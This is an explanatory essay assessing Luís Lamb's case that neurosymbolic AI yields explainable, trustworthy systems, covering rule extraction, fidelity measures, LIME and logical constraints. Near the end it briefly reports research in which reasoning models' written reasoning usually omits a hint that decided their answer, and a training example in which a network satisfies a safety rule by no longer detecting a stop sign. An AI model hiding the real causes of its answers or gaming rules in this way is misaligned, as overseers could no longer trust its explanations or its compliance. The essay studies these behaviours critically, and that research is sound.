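# Luís Lamb's argument that neurosymbolic AI enables explainable and trustworthy systems

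## What does Lamb claim, and has his case against pure deep learning held up?

Neurosymbolic AI combines learning in neural networks with knowledge and reasoning expressed in symbols, usually logic. Luís C. Lamb, a Brazilian computer scientist, has worked in the field since the early 2000s. He argues that it can produce systems whose behaviour people can explain and check, and therefore have grounds to trust, which deep learning alone cannot do. He makes this argument most fully in a paper written with Artur d'Avila Garcez of City, University of London.

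Lamb came to neural networks from logic. His research page, *Luís C. Lamb*, lists a doctorate from Imperial College London in 2000, with a thesis on the proof theory of conditional logic, the study of "if ... then" statements. One of his supervisors was the logician Dov Gabbay, and in 2009 Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay published the book *Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Reasoning*. Lamb spent most of his career as a professor at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul and served as the state's secretary for innovation, science and technology from 2019 to 2022. According to a biography from the Swedish research network ELLIIT, *Focus Period Halmstad University 2026* (2026), he is now a full professor at Stony Brook University in the United States and previously directed AI teams at Boeing.

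### Networks, symbols and two kinds of representation

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. In training, a program compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, a method called gradient descent. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit statements, such as "the father of someone's mother is that person's grandfather", and uses rules to draw conclusions from them.

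A phone can hold both localist and distributed representations. Its contact list has a single entry for the owner's grandmother, which is a localist representation because the concept has its own identifier. The photo app may use a distributed representation, describing her face with a few hundred numbers, none of which means "grandmother" on its own. Similar faces give similar numbers, so this representation works well despite bad lighting or a new haircut. The contact entry is better for rules, such as letting calls from family through at night.

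D'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, find this distinction more useful than the old debate over "neurons versus symbols", which they consider vague. They also correct two common simplifications by noting that some neural networks use localist representations and that symbolic systems can learn from data. A familiar example of such a symbolic system is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a sequence of yes-or-no questions.

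### The argument of "The 3rd Wave"

The joint paper carries the subtitle *The 3rd Wave*. Its argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Deep networks are brittle, in that small deliberate changes to an input can produce a wrong output. Nobody has a formal account of what a given network computes. Training also takes very large amounts of data, computing power and energy.
2. To trust a system, people need a description of it that they can query and check.
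3. Logic supplies such a description. It is precise, it comes with a theory of correct inference, and computer scientists already use it to analyse programs.
4. Researchers can translate logic into networks and networks back into logic, so a system can keep the benefits of learning from data.

Translating between rules and neural networks is the central technical step. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb compare it to a compiler, which turns human-readable code into machine instructions. A researcher can turn rules into a network's starting weights, or add a penalty to the training error when the network breaks a rule. An extraction algorithm then acts as a decompiler, deriving rules from the trained network. These rules can then guide further training. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb call this loop the neurosymbolic cycle.

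Trust may not require a description of how a system works. Patients take some medicines because trials have shown that they help, even though nobody fully understands how they work, and people could likewise trust a network because of its test results. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb accept that some people, such as a patient receiving a diagnosis, may be content without an explanation. But they hold that most uses still need one, either to improve the system or to justify relying on it.

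They name five ingredients for a neurosymbolic system. Gradient-based optimisation handles large amounts of data. Modularity divides the network into parts that a person can refer to separately. A symbolic language describes what those parts have learned; the authors favour first-order logic, which has variables and words such as "all" and "some", along with related logics for time, knowledge and rules with exceptions. Reasoning, inside or outside the network, draws conclusions from the descriptions. Constraint satisfaction feeds the conclusions back into learning. They admit that researchers disagree on how best to combine these ingredients. They also reject single-block networks with millions of parameters, even if the human brain turns out to work that way, because they consider the loss of modularity too serious. The industry did not follow this advice, and today's large language models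 have many thousands of times as many parameters.

The paper borrows a comparison from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In this comparison, deep learning corresponds to System 1 and symbolic reasoning to System 2. Kahneman said at a 2020 conference that System 2 involves the manipulation of symbols, which d'Avila Garcez and Lamb welcome as support. But the analogy illustrates their proposal and does little to prove it, because Kahneman's fuller view fits less well. In the debate remarks transcribed in HackerNoon's *Artificial Intelligence Drawing Inspiration From Human Capabilities*, he said that System 1 knows language and cannot be called non-symbolic, and he placed common sense and causality in System 1 as well. If he is right, the psychology gives no reason to think common sense must come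 from a separate symbolic layer.

The journal version has a somewhat narrower aim. In the 2020 abstract, the aim was to find the key ingredients of "the next wave of AI systems", whereas in the abstract of *Neurosymbolic AI*, Garcez and Lamb (2023) aim to find the most important ingredients of neurosymbolic systems. They also dropped a sentence on how twenty years of research shed light on trust, safety and accountability, and added commonsense reasoning and causal explanation as directions for future work. Both abstracts open with the same concerns about trust.

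### From the 2020 debate to the 2026 talks

Lamb took the argument to a wider audience on 23 December 2020, at an online debate that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, organised with Vincent Boucher of Montréal.AI. According to the HackerNoon transcript, Lamb said that AI needs models based on sound logic to "explain what the neural learning process is doing". He then cited his and his co-authors' proof that neural networks can soundly compute programs in modal and temporal logic, the logics of possibility and time. He also mentioned uses in robotics and in training simulators at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In written closing words for *AI Debate 2* (2020), Lamb called for integrating machine learning and logical reasoning "to build interpretable and explainable AI systems and technologies".

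The formal result shows only that a researcher can build a network from a logic program so that the network computes the program's consequences. Training the network on new data then changes its weights, and the original program may no longer describe it. A network that starts with random weights has no original program. In both cases, the explanation depends on extracting rules after training.

Lamb's academic homepage, *Luís C. Lamb DIC, PhD*, lists further appearances, including a joint podcast with Marcus in June 2021 and a University of São Paulo seminar in February 2022. The notes to the podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk's *#54 Gary Marcus and Luis Lamb*, list its topics as the limits of deep learning, objections from the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, and the "semantic foundation" that robust AI requires. C4AI's *Perspectives in A.I. Seminar* (2022) announced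 the São Paulo talk, "Building Robust AI Models", as an account of the field's past, present and future.

Lamb was still making the case in 2026, with a keynote at Imperial College in March and a tutorial at an online summer school in August. His most detailed recent statement is the abstract for his 22 September talk in Halmstad, Sweden, in the programme of ELLIIT's *Focus Period Symposium on Robust AI for Science and Industry* (2026). In it, he calls neurosymbolic AI "the natural architecture for agentic AI systems", meaning systems in which a language model takes actions as well as producing text. The approach combines the flexibility of language models with the provable guarantees of formal methods.

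The talk draws on RAIL (Reasoning, Assurances, Interfacing, Learning), a framework that Lamb developed with colleagues to place any system on four scales:

- how it reasons, with learned pattern matching at one end and formal logic at the other;
- what assurance it offers, from tests applied from outside to verification built into the design;
- how it represents information, from vectors of numbers alone to symbols alone;
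- how much it learns, from nothing at all to continual learning that is itself neurosymbolic.

Lamb also proposes NeSyOps, a practice that adds a verification stage to the procedures companies already use to run AI. This stage uses a rule base that the company keeps separate from the agent.

In 2020, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb wrote mainly about what deep learning could not do. In 2026, Lamb accepts the abilities of language models and asks for guarantees about their use. His later position is easier to defend because making a network more capable does not make it provably correct.

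### Extrapolation beyond the training data

In 2020, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb wrote that deep learning alone fails at tasks involving cause and effect when the examples come from "outside the distribution of the training data". Their simplest illustration is the function f(x) = x, which returns its input unchanged. A symbolic program does this exactly for every number, but a trained network may not. Suppose the network uses a common type of unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. Far outside the training range, such a network always computes some straight line ax + b. If training on numbers between 0 and 1 leaves the slope a at 1.01 in that outer region, the error at x = 0.5 may be too small to notice, while at x = 1,000,000 it is about 10,000.

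The example does not show that networks cannot extrapolate, because a single linear unit with a weight of 1 and zero bias computes f(x) = x exactly. It supports the narrower conclusion that training on a limited range may not find such a solution. The network's design, the data and the training method all affect whether it does.

The paper's examples of where neurosymbolic AI was needed allow a more direct test. One is a question from a commonsense dataset (when it got dark outside, did snowflakes fall or did the moon become visible?), and another is a small puzzle about where Daniel left the milk after walking through several rooms. Current language models answer both without any symbolic module. These questions may appear in their training text, but the models also answer new variants with different names and objects. The 2020 claim was too strong as a general statement about deep learning.

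The remaining case against pure deep learning is harder to judge, because successful systems now combine neural and symbolic methods. In an interview published as Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), Marcus maintains that pure language models are fundamentally limited and that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Suppose a language model writes a short program to add two numbers. The model found the rule, and an ordinary symbolic interpreter applies it. The program works for numbers that weren't in the model's training data, so the system as a whole extrapolates. Marcus can count this as a success for hybrid design, but a defender of deep learning can reply that a general network learned to write the program without being given a theory of addition.

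Lamb's wide definition makes the dispute harder to settle. In the Halmstad abstract he says that many high-impact systems "are already neurosymbolic, whether or not by design". If any network with a symbolic tool attached qualifies, almost every recent AI success supports his thesis, and few failures could count against it. A fair test would compare the same network with and without the symbolic part. Researchers in the field also remain cautious about closer integration. Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen call the seamless combination of neural and symbolic methods at practical scale "an open challenge" in *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*, their report on a seminar at the Dagstuhl research centre in Germany. Lamb, by contrast, describes neurosymbolic methods as moving from the lab into production. The two assessments are compatible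 if industry mostly uses loose couplings, in which a network and a symbolic program exchange inputs and outputs.

### Are networks "essentially propositional"?

The most technical part of the 2020 diagnosis comes from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who complained of the "propositional fixation" of neural networks. Propositional logic treats each fact as a single unit that is either true or false. It can express "Ana is Rui's grandmother" but can't make a statement about every grandmother at once, which first-order logic can do because it has variables.

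First-order logic can state the grandfather rule in one line: for all X, Y and Z, if X is the father of Z and Z is the mother of Y, then X is the grandfather of Y. A propositional system can't use variables to stand for people, so it needs a separate copy of the rule for every way of assigning people to X, Y and Z. With n people that makes n³ copies, so ten people require 1,000 and a thousand people require a billion. Each new family member requires more copies, whereas the first-order rule already applies to them.

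D'Avila Garcez and Lamb report that researchers had shown that neural networks can represent propositional logic, several of its extensions and fragments of first-order logic, but had not shown this for full first-order logic. They tie the limitation to the simple models of the neuron then in use. The lack of such a result does not prove that neural networks cannot represent full first-order logic.

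The limit applies to any machine with a fixed memory, including a laptop running a logic program. Such a machine can handle only finitely many objects, and over a known finite set of objects every first-order statement reduces to a long propositional one. The practical question is whether a system stores one general rule or many separate cases. Some network designs come closer to storing a general rule than the word "propositional" suggests. A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, so a pattern learned with one name can carry over to another. Graph neural networks, which operate on points and the links between them, use the same weights for every point and therefore accept graphs of any size. Lamb helped develop this line of work. In 2019 he, Marcelo Prates, Moshe Vardi and others published a graph network for the version of the travelling salesman problem that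 asks whether a route shorter than a given length exists. Sharing weights avoids storing a separate copy of the rule for each case, though it does not guarantee correct answers on larger graphs.

Lamb has also helped test how well neural networks learn propositional logic. In *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks*, Tavares, Avelar, Flach, Nicolau, Lamb and Vardi (2020) trained networks to judge whether a given assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. They took formulas from optimisation problems, existing benchmarks and a random generator that let them vary how tightly a formula restricts its variables. Fairly small and shallow networks approximated the formulas from the optimisation problems very well. Smaller formulas seemed harder to learn, possibly because they supplied fewer satisfying examples, and loosely constrained random formulas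 were harder than tightly constrained ones. The study suggests that networks can learn a good deal of propositional logic from examples alone. But even a very good approximation can be wrong on some inputs, and anyone who needs a guarantee has to know which ones.

### Brittleness, data and energy

Researchers still make the complaints about reliability that they made about the models of 2020. At the Imperial workshop where Lamb gave his March keynote, Mohammad Albinhassan described ensuring the correctness of language model outputs as "a fundamental challenge", and Adam Dejl cited the models' opacity and unpredictability, according to the abstracts in SPIKE Research Group's *Neuro-symbolic AI Workshop* (2026). Both speakers were presenting neurosymbolic remedies, so they were giving their field's reasons for its work, not independent measurements of reliability.

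The brittleness of neural networks does not by itself favour logic. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe a network that classifies handwritten digits and is given a picture of a cat. It should have low confidence in every digit, but the usual design makes this difficult because it forces the ten confidence values to add up to one. At least one must therefore be 10% or more, and in practice the highest is often far above that. An engineer can reduce the problem by adding a "none of these" category, which involves no symbolic reasoning. Symbolic systems are also brittle, as when a rule that birds fly is applied to penguins. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb acknowledge this brittleness when they write that researchers looked to neural networks to cure it.

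The 2020 paper criticizes deep learning's use of data and energy but gives no measured comparison. It says that the field lacks standard benchmarks and calls for tests that cover learning from less data and energy consumption. Some later results are encouraging. Albinhassan reports that language models with one billion parameters, when a symbolic checker restricts their output, consistently outperform much larger models on tasks such as planning and combinatorial reasoning. This means a smaller model can be used for those tasks, but that model was still trained on a large body of text, so the result is little evidence on whether symbolic methods reduce the need for data. The summer school where Lamb taught in August, Centaur AI's *Neuro-Symbolic AI Summer School 2026* (2026), still listed learning with less data and computation among the main open problems of AI.

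### The bitter lesson

Sutton's objection, one of the topics of the 2021 podcast, applies to the strategy behind the whole programme. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers spent years building expert knowledge into systems that were then beaten by ones using search and learning on a larger scale. If the pattern holds, hand-written rules help a system in the short run but limit it later.

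Sutton was also on Lamb's panel at the 2020 debate, where he raised a different complaint. According to VentureBeat, he said that the argument between neural networks and symbolic systems is about methods, and that researchers have yet to work out what goal those methods should serve. He proposed maximising reward as the goal.

D'Avila Garcez and Lamb concede much of the bitter lesson in their joint paper. They write that AI will not come from building expert systems by hand, and they assign learning to gradient descent because it works. In their cycle, many of the rules come from a trained network rather than an expert. The lesson applies more strongly to their other proposal, in which people write rules in advance and penalise the network for breaking them. A wrong or crude rule would limit what the network can learn from further data.

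Sutton also criticizes language models. According to the episode description of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), he considers them a dead end, which the host attributes to their inability to learn on the job. That criticism calls for continual learning but gives no particular support to logic.

The bitter lesson is about performance, whereas Lamb's main concern is trust. A network can succeed at every task its developers set and still leave them unable to say why it gave a particular answer. Scaling up the network doesn't remove the need for a description that people can check. Logic can meet that need only if the rules researchers extract from a network accurately describe it.

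## Can rules extracted from a neural network explain it?

D'Avila Garcez and Lamb compare one step of the neurosymbolic cycle, known as knowledge extraction, to a decompiler. Their case for explainable AI depends on this step more than on any other. An invented loan decision, simple enough to check by hand, can illustrate the whole cycle.

Suppose a bank records three facts about each applicant, as 1 for yes and 0 for no: stable income (A), existing debt (B) and an address in a favoured postcode (C). The bank starts from the rule "approve if A and not B". To compile this rule into a single unit, a programmer gives A a weight of 2, B a weight of −3 and C a weight of 0, and has the unit approve whenever the weighted sum exceeds 1. The bank then trains the unit on past decisions. Its loan officers used to favour one postcode, so training raises the weight of C to 2, and the unit now approves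 when

2A − 3B + 2C > 1.

Of the eight possible applicants, the unit approves the three who have no debt and have a stable income, the favoured postcode or both. The exact rule is therefore "(A or C) and not B". Once the bank can read this rule, it can forbid using the postcode in the next round of training, and the cycle starts again.

The comparison with software fails at the training step, because the bank has to recover the new rule from the trained unit itself, while a programmer still has the source code of a compiled program.

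### Questioning the network

The simplest extraction method tries every combination of inputs. A network with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, or 8 for three inputs and about a billion for 30. For 100 inputs, a computer checking a billion combinations a second would need roughly 40 trillion years. Examining one unit at a time helps only when each unit has few inputs. A single unit with n yes-or-no inputs also has up to 2ⁿ combinations, according to the systematic review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023).

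*Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) describes a method for extracting rules without testing every possible input. Lamb was not an author of this work, but his joint paper with Garcez relies on it. The method puts the possible inputs in a partial order, so that one output from the network can settle several cases. In the loan unit, income and postcode can only raise the sum, and debt can only lower it. An applicant with all three scores 1, and the unit refuses. Every other applicant with debt scores less, so this one query settles four cases. A second query shows that the unit approves an applicant with income alone, which also settles the case of income plus postcode. Two more queries cover the applicant with only the postcode and the applicant with nothing, making four queries instead of the eight needed to test every case. Further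 steps simplify the extracted rules.

Rule extraction is sound if every extracted rule is true of the network, and complete if the rules cover everything the network does. Garcez and colleagues proved that their method is both sound and complete for what they call regular networks. Other networks contain regular subnetworks, so the method extracts rules from each of these and combines them. They proved that the combined rules are sound, but did not prove that they are complete.

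Later researchers have also extracted rules by querying the network. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations* (2022) treats the network as a teacher that answers a learner's queries, and the learner builds a set of rules from the answers.

### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is the share of cases in which an explanation predicts the same output as the model it explains. It differs from accuracy, which compares predictions with the truth, so a faithful explanation has to reproduce the model's mistakes.

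Suppose an analyst at the bank describes the trained unit with a shorter rule, "A and not B". This rule is easier to read than the exact one and agrees with the unit on seven of the eight possible applicants, a fidelity of 87.5%. It fails only for the applicant who has no stable income and no debt but lives in the favoured postcode, which is the only case that would have revealed that the unit uses the postcode.

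D'Avila Garcez and Lamb raise the problem of proxies, variables that stand in for others. Many companies responded to the European Union's data protection law by removing protected variables such as gender and race from their systems. Other variables often carry much of the same information, so the bias can remain while the evidence of it disappears. If the bank's favoured postcode is mostly home to one ethnic group, deleting ethnicity leaves the bias in place. The postcode at least appears in the exact rule, but the bank would still need data on who lives there to recognise it as a proxy.

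A rule can have a high fidelity score and still omit a factor the network uses, because the score is an average over a set of cases. The 87.5% figure counts all eight types of applicant equally. If only one real applicant in 200 has the postcode and neither income nor debt, the short rule reaches 99.5% fidelity on the bank's actual applicants and still omits the postcode.

Soundness does not solve this problem either. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb rank it above fidelity, arguing that a sound method will provably converge to high fidelity. But the rule "if A and not B, approve" is true of the unit whenever it applies. An extraction that produced only this rule would be sound, but an auditor would learn nothing from it about the postcode. Finding hidden bias requires completeness, or at least a search of the cases that the rules don't cover.

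### The criticism of LIME

Many current tools explain one decision at a time. The best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), a post-hoc method, meaning it explains a trained model without changing it. To explain why a model gave one applicant a 40% risk of default, LIME generates thousands of hypothetical applicants and has the model score each one. It then fits a simple linear formula to the scores, giving the most weight to applicants who resemble the real one, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

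D'Avila Garcez and Lamb complain that many recent methods no longer measure fidelity, so an explanation that seems excellent may be "simply wrong". They single out LIME, citing *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and Garcez, 2019) as evidence.

That study tests whether an explanation correctly shows what would have changed a model's decision. In its example, a bank's model refuses a loan to Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, but would have approved it at $35,000. The researchers find the true change, $3,000, by raising the salary in the model's input until the decision flips, then calculate the change that the explanation's formula implies. If the formula implies $9,000, that is bad advice for Mr Jones, even if the formula correctly predicts the refusal. An estimate passes if it is less than 0.25 from the true change after the variable is rescaled, and the fidelity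 score is the percentage of estimates that pass.

White and Garcez compared LIME with their own method, CLEAR, on five public datasets. They used a neural network for four of the datasets and another kind of classifier for the fifth, which covers iris flowers. They explained 100 cases per test and repeated each experiment 20 times. Like LIME, CLEAR fits a local formula, but it picks invented cases that lie between the real case and the point where the decision flips, and it allows curves and interactions between variables. An optional step adds the flip points to the data.

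| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR with flip points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris flowers | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit card default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

The last column makes CLEAR look better than it is, because the formula has already been fitted to the points it is tested on. The middle column does not have this problem, and LIME still does much worse there on every dataset.

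LIME scored 12% on the credit data, but its formula still put over 94% of the cases in the right class, which is a good result by the usual definition of fidelity. White and Garcez acknowledge that LIME's designers did not build it for their test, but argue that a satisfactory explanation should answer what-if questions anyway. This is reasonable for a refused applicant who wants to know what to change, though someone who only wants to know which variables mattered may need less. The criticism of LIME is therefore sound for one important use but too sweeping as a general verdict. It also applies in part to CLEAR, which failed on 61% of its estimates for the credit data when it did not have the flip points.

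Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi's later paper *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (2021) proposed measuring local fidelity alongside whether a method gives the same explanation when run twice on the same case, and how well the explanation shows what to change to get a different outcome. In a 2023 follow-up co-written with Garcez, White and Ngan adapted CLEAR to images. In a medical imaging case, it outperformed LIME and another popular method, Grad-CAM, by 27% on average. The researchers devised the scoring method themselves, so this is weaker support than an outside comparison would be.

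### When the rule base is as large as the network

A network with millions of weights might yield a million rules, too many for anyone to read. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb accept that a large rule base may be no clearer than a large network for understanding the whole model. They reply that it is still clearer about individual cases, because it supplies a proof trace, a record of the steps that led to the conclusion. For the applicant with only the postcode, the trace would be: C is true, so "A or C" is true; B is false, so "not B" is true; therefore approve. A customer or a regulator can dispute a particular step in that trace, which they could not do with a list of the numbers that passed through the network.

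The reply is good if the rules are faithful in the case at hand. With the shorter rule, the trace for the same applicant ends in a refusal, although the network approved the loan. Running both on that applicant easily exposes the mismatch. A subtler error can survive this check. For an applicant with stable income, no debt and the favoured postcode, the short rule and the network both approve, and the trace lists only the income and the lack of debt. That reason is true and sufficient, but the trace doesn't show that the postcode alone would have been enough.

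The size of a rule base also depends on the language of the rules. Suppose a unit has 20 inputs and approves whenever at least ten of them are true. Describing it with "if ... and ... then" rules takes 184,756 rules, one for every possible choice of ten inputs. A language that allows "at least 10 of these 20" needs only one rule. The longer list can't be shortened, because each rule covers a case that no other rule covers.

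Even a short extracted rule can be hard to verify. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) studied the problem of deciding whether a given rule holds for a given network, and knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules despite some 30 years of work on extracting them. For networks built from common simple units, the problem is co-NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a counterexample that refutes a rule, but no known method can always quickly confirm that none exists. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network that outputs 1 only when the puzzle has a solution. The rule "the output always stays below 1" then holds only if the puzzle has no solution, so a fast method for checking rules would also solve these puzzles quickly. Deciding whether a set of rules contradicts itself, or whether it covers every input, is at least as hard.

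This result fits d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's admission that soundness is normally associated with exponential complexity, so in practice a measure of fidelity may be all that is available. The result concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to check. It also does not prove that checking must take exponential time.

Accurate rules are also harder to extract from deeper networks. Researchers have extracted rules layer by layer from deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network built as a stack of simpler ones. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019), a survey that Garcez and Lamb wrote with four colleagues, reports that extraction is fast and effective for the first layer but loses accuracy at higher layers. These losses can compound: if the rules for each layer were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, the combined rules for ten layers would be right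 about 60% of the time. Garcez and Lamb take the losses as a sign that what the network had learned was less modular than researchers had hoped. They suggest designs that separate the modules more strictly, which would help with future networks more than with existing ones.

They listed efficient and provably sound rule extraction from very large networks as the first of three immediate challenges for the field. The 2019 survey had already reported that the sound method of 2001 and similar methods do not scale well to current networks.

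### What the systematic reviews found

*Symbols and Neurons*, a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano published in July 2026, provides the broadest recent evidence. It covers 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks, and 79 of those studies extract rules or other symbolic descriptions after training. For tabular data, such as loan records, short rule lists and small decision trees often reach high fidelity once researchers have pruned them. For images, the rule sets either grow too large to read or explain only a few cases. The trade-off in the loan example therefore appears in practice, and it is worst for images, the kind of data that made deep learning famous.

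Stan and colleagues also warn that writing something as a rule does not make it understandable. Understanding depends largely on the rule's length, its layout and whether its terms mean anything to the reader. A rule about 40 separate pixels is symbolic, but a doctor would learn nothing from it. Few of the studies they reviewed tested their explanations on people. The open problems they list include formal reasoning at the scale of today's large general-purpose models and measuring causal faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation gives the actual causes of an output. The first challenge of 2020 therefore still has no general solution.

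*Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, an earlier and narrower review by Michel--Delétie and Sarker, covers 54 conference papers from 2021 and 2022. All but two dealt with interpretability, but few assessed how well their explanations matched the system's actual decisions (fidelity). The papers had no standard measures, and only a handful included user studies. On this evidence, much neurosymbolic research has the same fault that d'Avila Garcez and Lamb had found in other explanation methods when they argued that those methods had abandoned fidelity.

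Most of the papers that Michel--Delétie and Sarker classified try to avoid the problem by making part of the decision process readable, so that nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards. Where the rules themselves make the decision, fidelity is no longer an issue for that part of the system, but it still is for any network that supplies the rules with their inputs.

### Two rivals

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by analysing its internal computations. In the loan unit, a researcher would find the weight of 2 on the postcode, set it to zero and see the postcode-only applicant's approval change to a refusal. This gives evidence about causes, which matching outputs alone cannot provide. Two networks can produce identical outputs through different computations, and a rule extracted only from inputs and outputs fits both equally well.

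Researchers in this field can also measure fidelity. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced part of each layer of a small language model with components that are easier to interpret. The altered model's first choice for the next piece of text matched the original's in about half of the test prompts. This figure is not comparable with 87.5% on a yes-or-no decision, because a language model chooses among many thousands of options, but the altered model was still far from a full account of the original.

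Work from late 2026 suggests that neural networks may be easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed the standard view that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

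If these findings hold for other models, large networks are more localist than d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's contrast between neural and symbolic representation implies. That would help rule extraction, since the rules could refer to neurons with known meanings. But knowing what each neuron does isn't enough to explain a network's answer. Researchers still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce it, and then measure how often that account is right.

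The other alternative to rule extraction is to read the reasoning that many language models write out in ordinary language before they answer. Stan and colleagues caution that these explanations may not reflect the model's internal mechanisms and are prone to rationalisation.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, though newer models may differ. Like the postcode in the loan example, the hint decided the outcome but was usually missing from the stated reasons.

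An extraction method that compared the same models' answers with and without the hint would detect its influence, because it relies on what a model does rather than what the model writes about itself. This is an advantage over written reasoning. But the researchers knew to test for the hint because they had planted it. A language model can receive far more possible texts than any method could try, so the extracted rules can also omit an influence that nobody thinks to test.

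## Can logical constraints and hybrid designs make a system safer?

Extraction describes a network after it has learned. A more direct route to safety is to write the rules first and try to make the system follow them. For example, an engineer could build the rule "if there is a stop sign, brake" into the weights of a self-driving car's network, add it to the training loss (the error that training reduces), or put it in a separate program that works on the network's output. The guarantee depends on which method the engineer chooses.

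### Three places to put a rule

Before training, the loan unit's weights made it compute "approve if A and not B" exactly. In *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025) show how to encode any formula of propositional logic in the weights of a restricted Boltzmann machine. This network assigns a number called energy to every combination of true and false values and tends to settle on combinations with low energy. Their algorithm sets the weights so that the combinations that satisfy the formula have the lowest energy, and they prove that the translation is correct. For the stop-sign rule, "sign, no braking" would have a higher energy than the other three combinations.

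A computer can rank all the combinations when there are few variables, but it has to sample them when there are many, and the proof doesn't ensure that sampling will find one with the lowest energy. The guarantee also no longer holds once further training changes the weights.

Including a rule in the training loss penalizes violations but does not guarantee that any particular output will follow the rule. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain this for a method called the Semantic Loss in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. The method applies the rule only during training, so even a network that never breaks it on the training data may break it on new data.

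The network might identify the sign while a separate program decides what to do about it. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with logic, gives zero probability to any answer that breaks the rules. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a safety shield, which either replaces an unsafe action the network proposes or removes unsafe actions before the network chooses. These are hard constraints, but they protect the car only if the program has correct information. If a shield relies on the network to detect stop signs and the network misses one, the car drives on without breaking any rule the shield can check.

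D'Avila Garcez and Lamb write that this kind of hybrid "may be the best option in practice", because reasoning is exact while learning is approximate. Lamb's 2026 proposal for a verification stage outside the agent uses the same design.

The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neurosymbolic systems into six types in a 2020 lecture. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb classify systems with rules in the weights as Type 4, those with rules in the loss as Type 5, and those with separate symbolic components as Types 2 and 3. Type 1 is ordinary deep learning with symbols, such as words, as input and output, and Type 6 would carry out full symbolic reasoning inside a network. Renkhoff and colleagues complain that it is often hard to tell which type a system belongs to, and they describe Type 5 as turning rules into templates for the network's structure, which sounds more like rules in the weights. The types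 are also based on how a system's parts are connected, so a system's type is a poor guide to its safety. For example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo is a Type 2 system, but its symbolic search improves its play without enforcing any safety rule.

### Logic Tensor Networks and the stop sign

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016) introduced one of the best-known ways to put rules in the training loss. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb present it as a way around the "propositional" limit of neural networks, because it puts first-order logic in the loss rather than in the network's structure. A Logic Tensor Network scores each logical statement between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and training adjusts the network to raise the scores. Users can also enter a new statement and see how well the trained network satisfies it.

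The original test used 14 people, some facts about who smoked and who was friends with whom, and general rules such as "friends of smokers smoke". One smoker had a friend who did not smoke, so the facts and rules could not all be completely true. Training therefore searched for the scores that fitted best overall. This suits rules of thumb that have exceptions, but it also means that training can leave a safety rule violated in one place if that improves the score elsewhere.

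For the stop-sign rule, let a be the network's confidence that there is a stop sign and b its confidence that the car should brake. One possible scoring function is

score = 1 − a + ab.

The score is low only when a is high and b is low. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, it is 0.28. Raising b to 0.9 gives 0.91, which is what the engineer wanted. But lowering a to 0.1 while b stays at 0.2 gives 0.92. The network can therefore satisfy the rule by no longer detecting the sign. An engineer who then queried the rule would see a reassuring score.

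Training would raise b and lower a at the same time. At the starting point, a small increase in b raises the score by 0.9 times the increase, and a small decrease in a raises it by 0.8 times the decrease. If training could adjust a and b directly in tiny steps, a² − (1 − b)² would stay constant. The car's confidence that it should brake (b) would rise to 1, but its confidence in the sign (a) would fall to about 0.41. If a started at 0.7 instead, it would fall to zero and b would stop at about 0.61. Labelled pictures of stop signs counteract this drift, so the risk is greatest with unlabelled images, where training relies on the rule alone.

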